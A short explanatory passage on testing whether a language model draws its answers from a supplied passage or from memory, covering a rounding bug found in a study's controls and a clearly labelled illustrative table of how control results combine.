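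This control can also expose mistakes in the software. In an earlier version of Fasolino's study, a rounding rule put one false passage into what was meant to be the clean condition. As a result, 14 answers went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, an imbalance that chance rarely produces. Edits that the software fails to make are just as easy to miss. In the new version, attempts to change a number in all three passages succeeded only 6% of the time, because most passages contained no suitable number. A tester should therefore record the edits actually made.

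Invented figures for 100 questions that a model answers correctly with a passage show how to read the controls together. The numbers are the answers that stay the same:

| Change to the prompt | Memory allowed | Passage only |
|---|---|---|
| None, run again | 97 | 97 |
| Unneeded passage replaced with unrelated text | 94 | 93 |
| Needed passage replaced with unrelated text | 60 | 4 |

With memory allowed, about three answers change by chance, another three because of the replacement itself, and 34 more because the evidence is missing. Testing with only the strict instruction would have put that last figure at 89. The two columns differ by 56 answers in the bottom row, which the model could have given from memory but didn't when instructed not to. For those 56, the test can't show whether the model originally copied the answer or recalled it.
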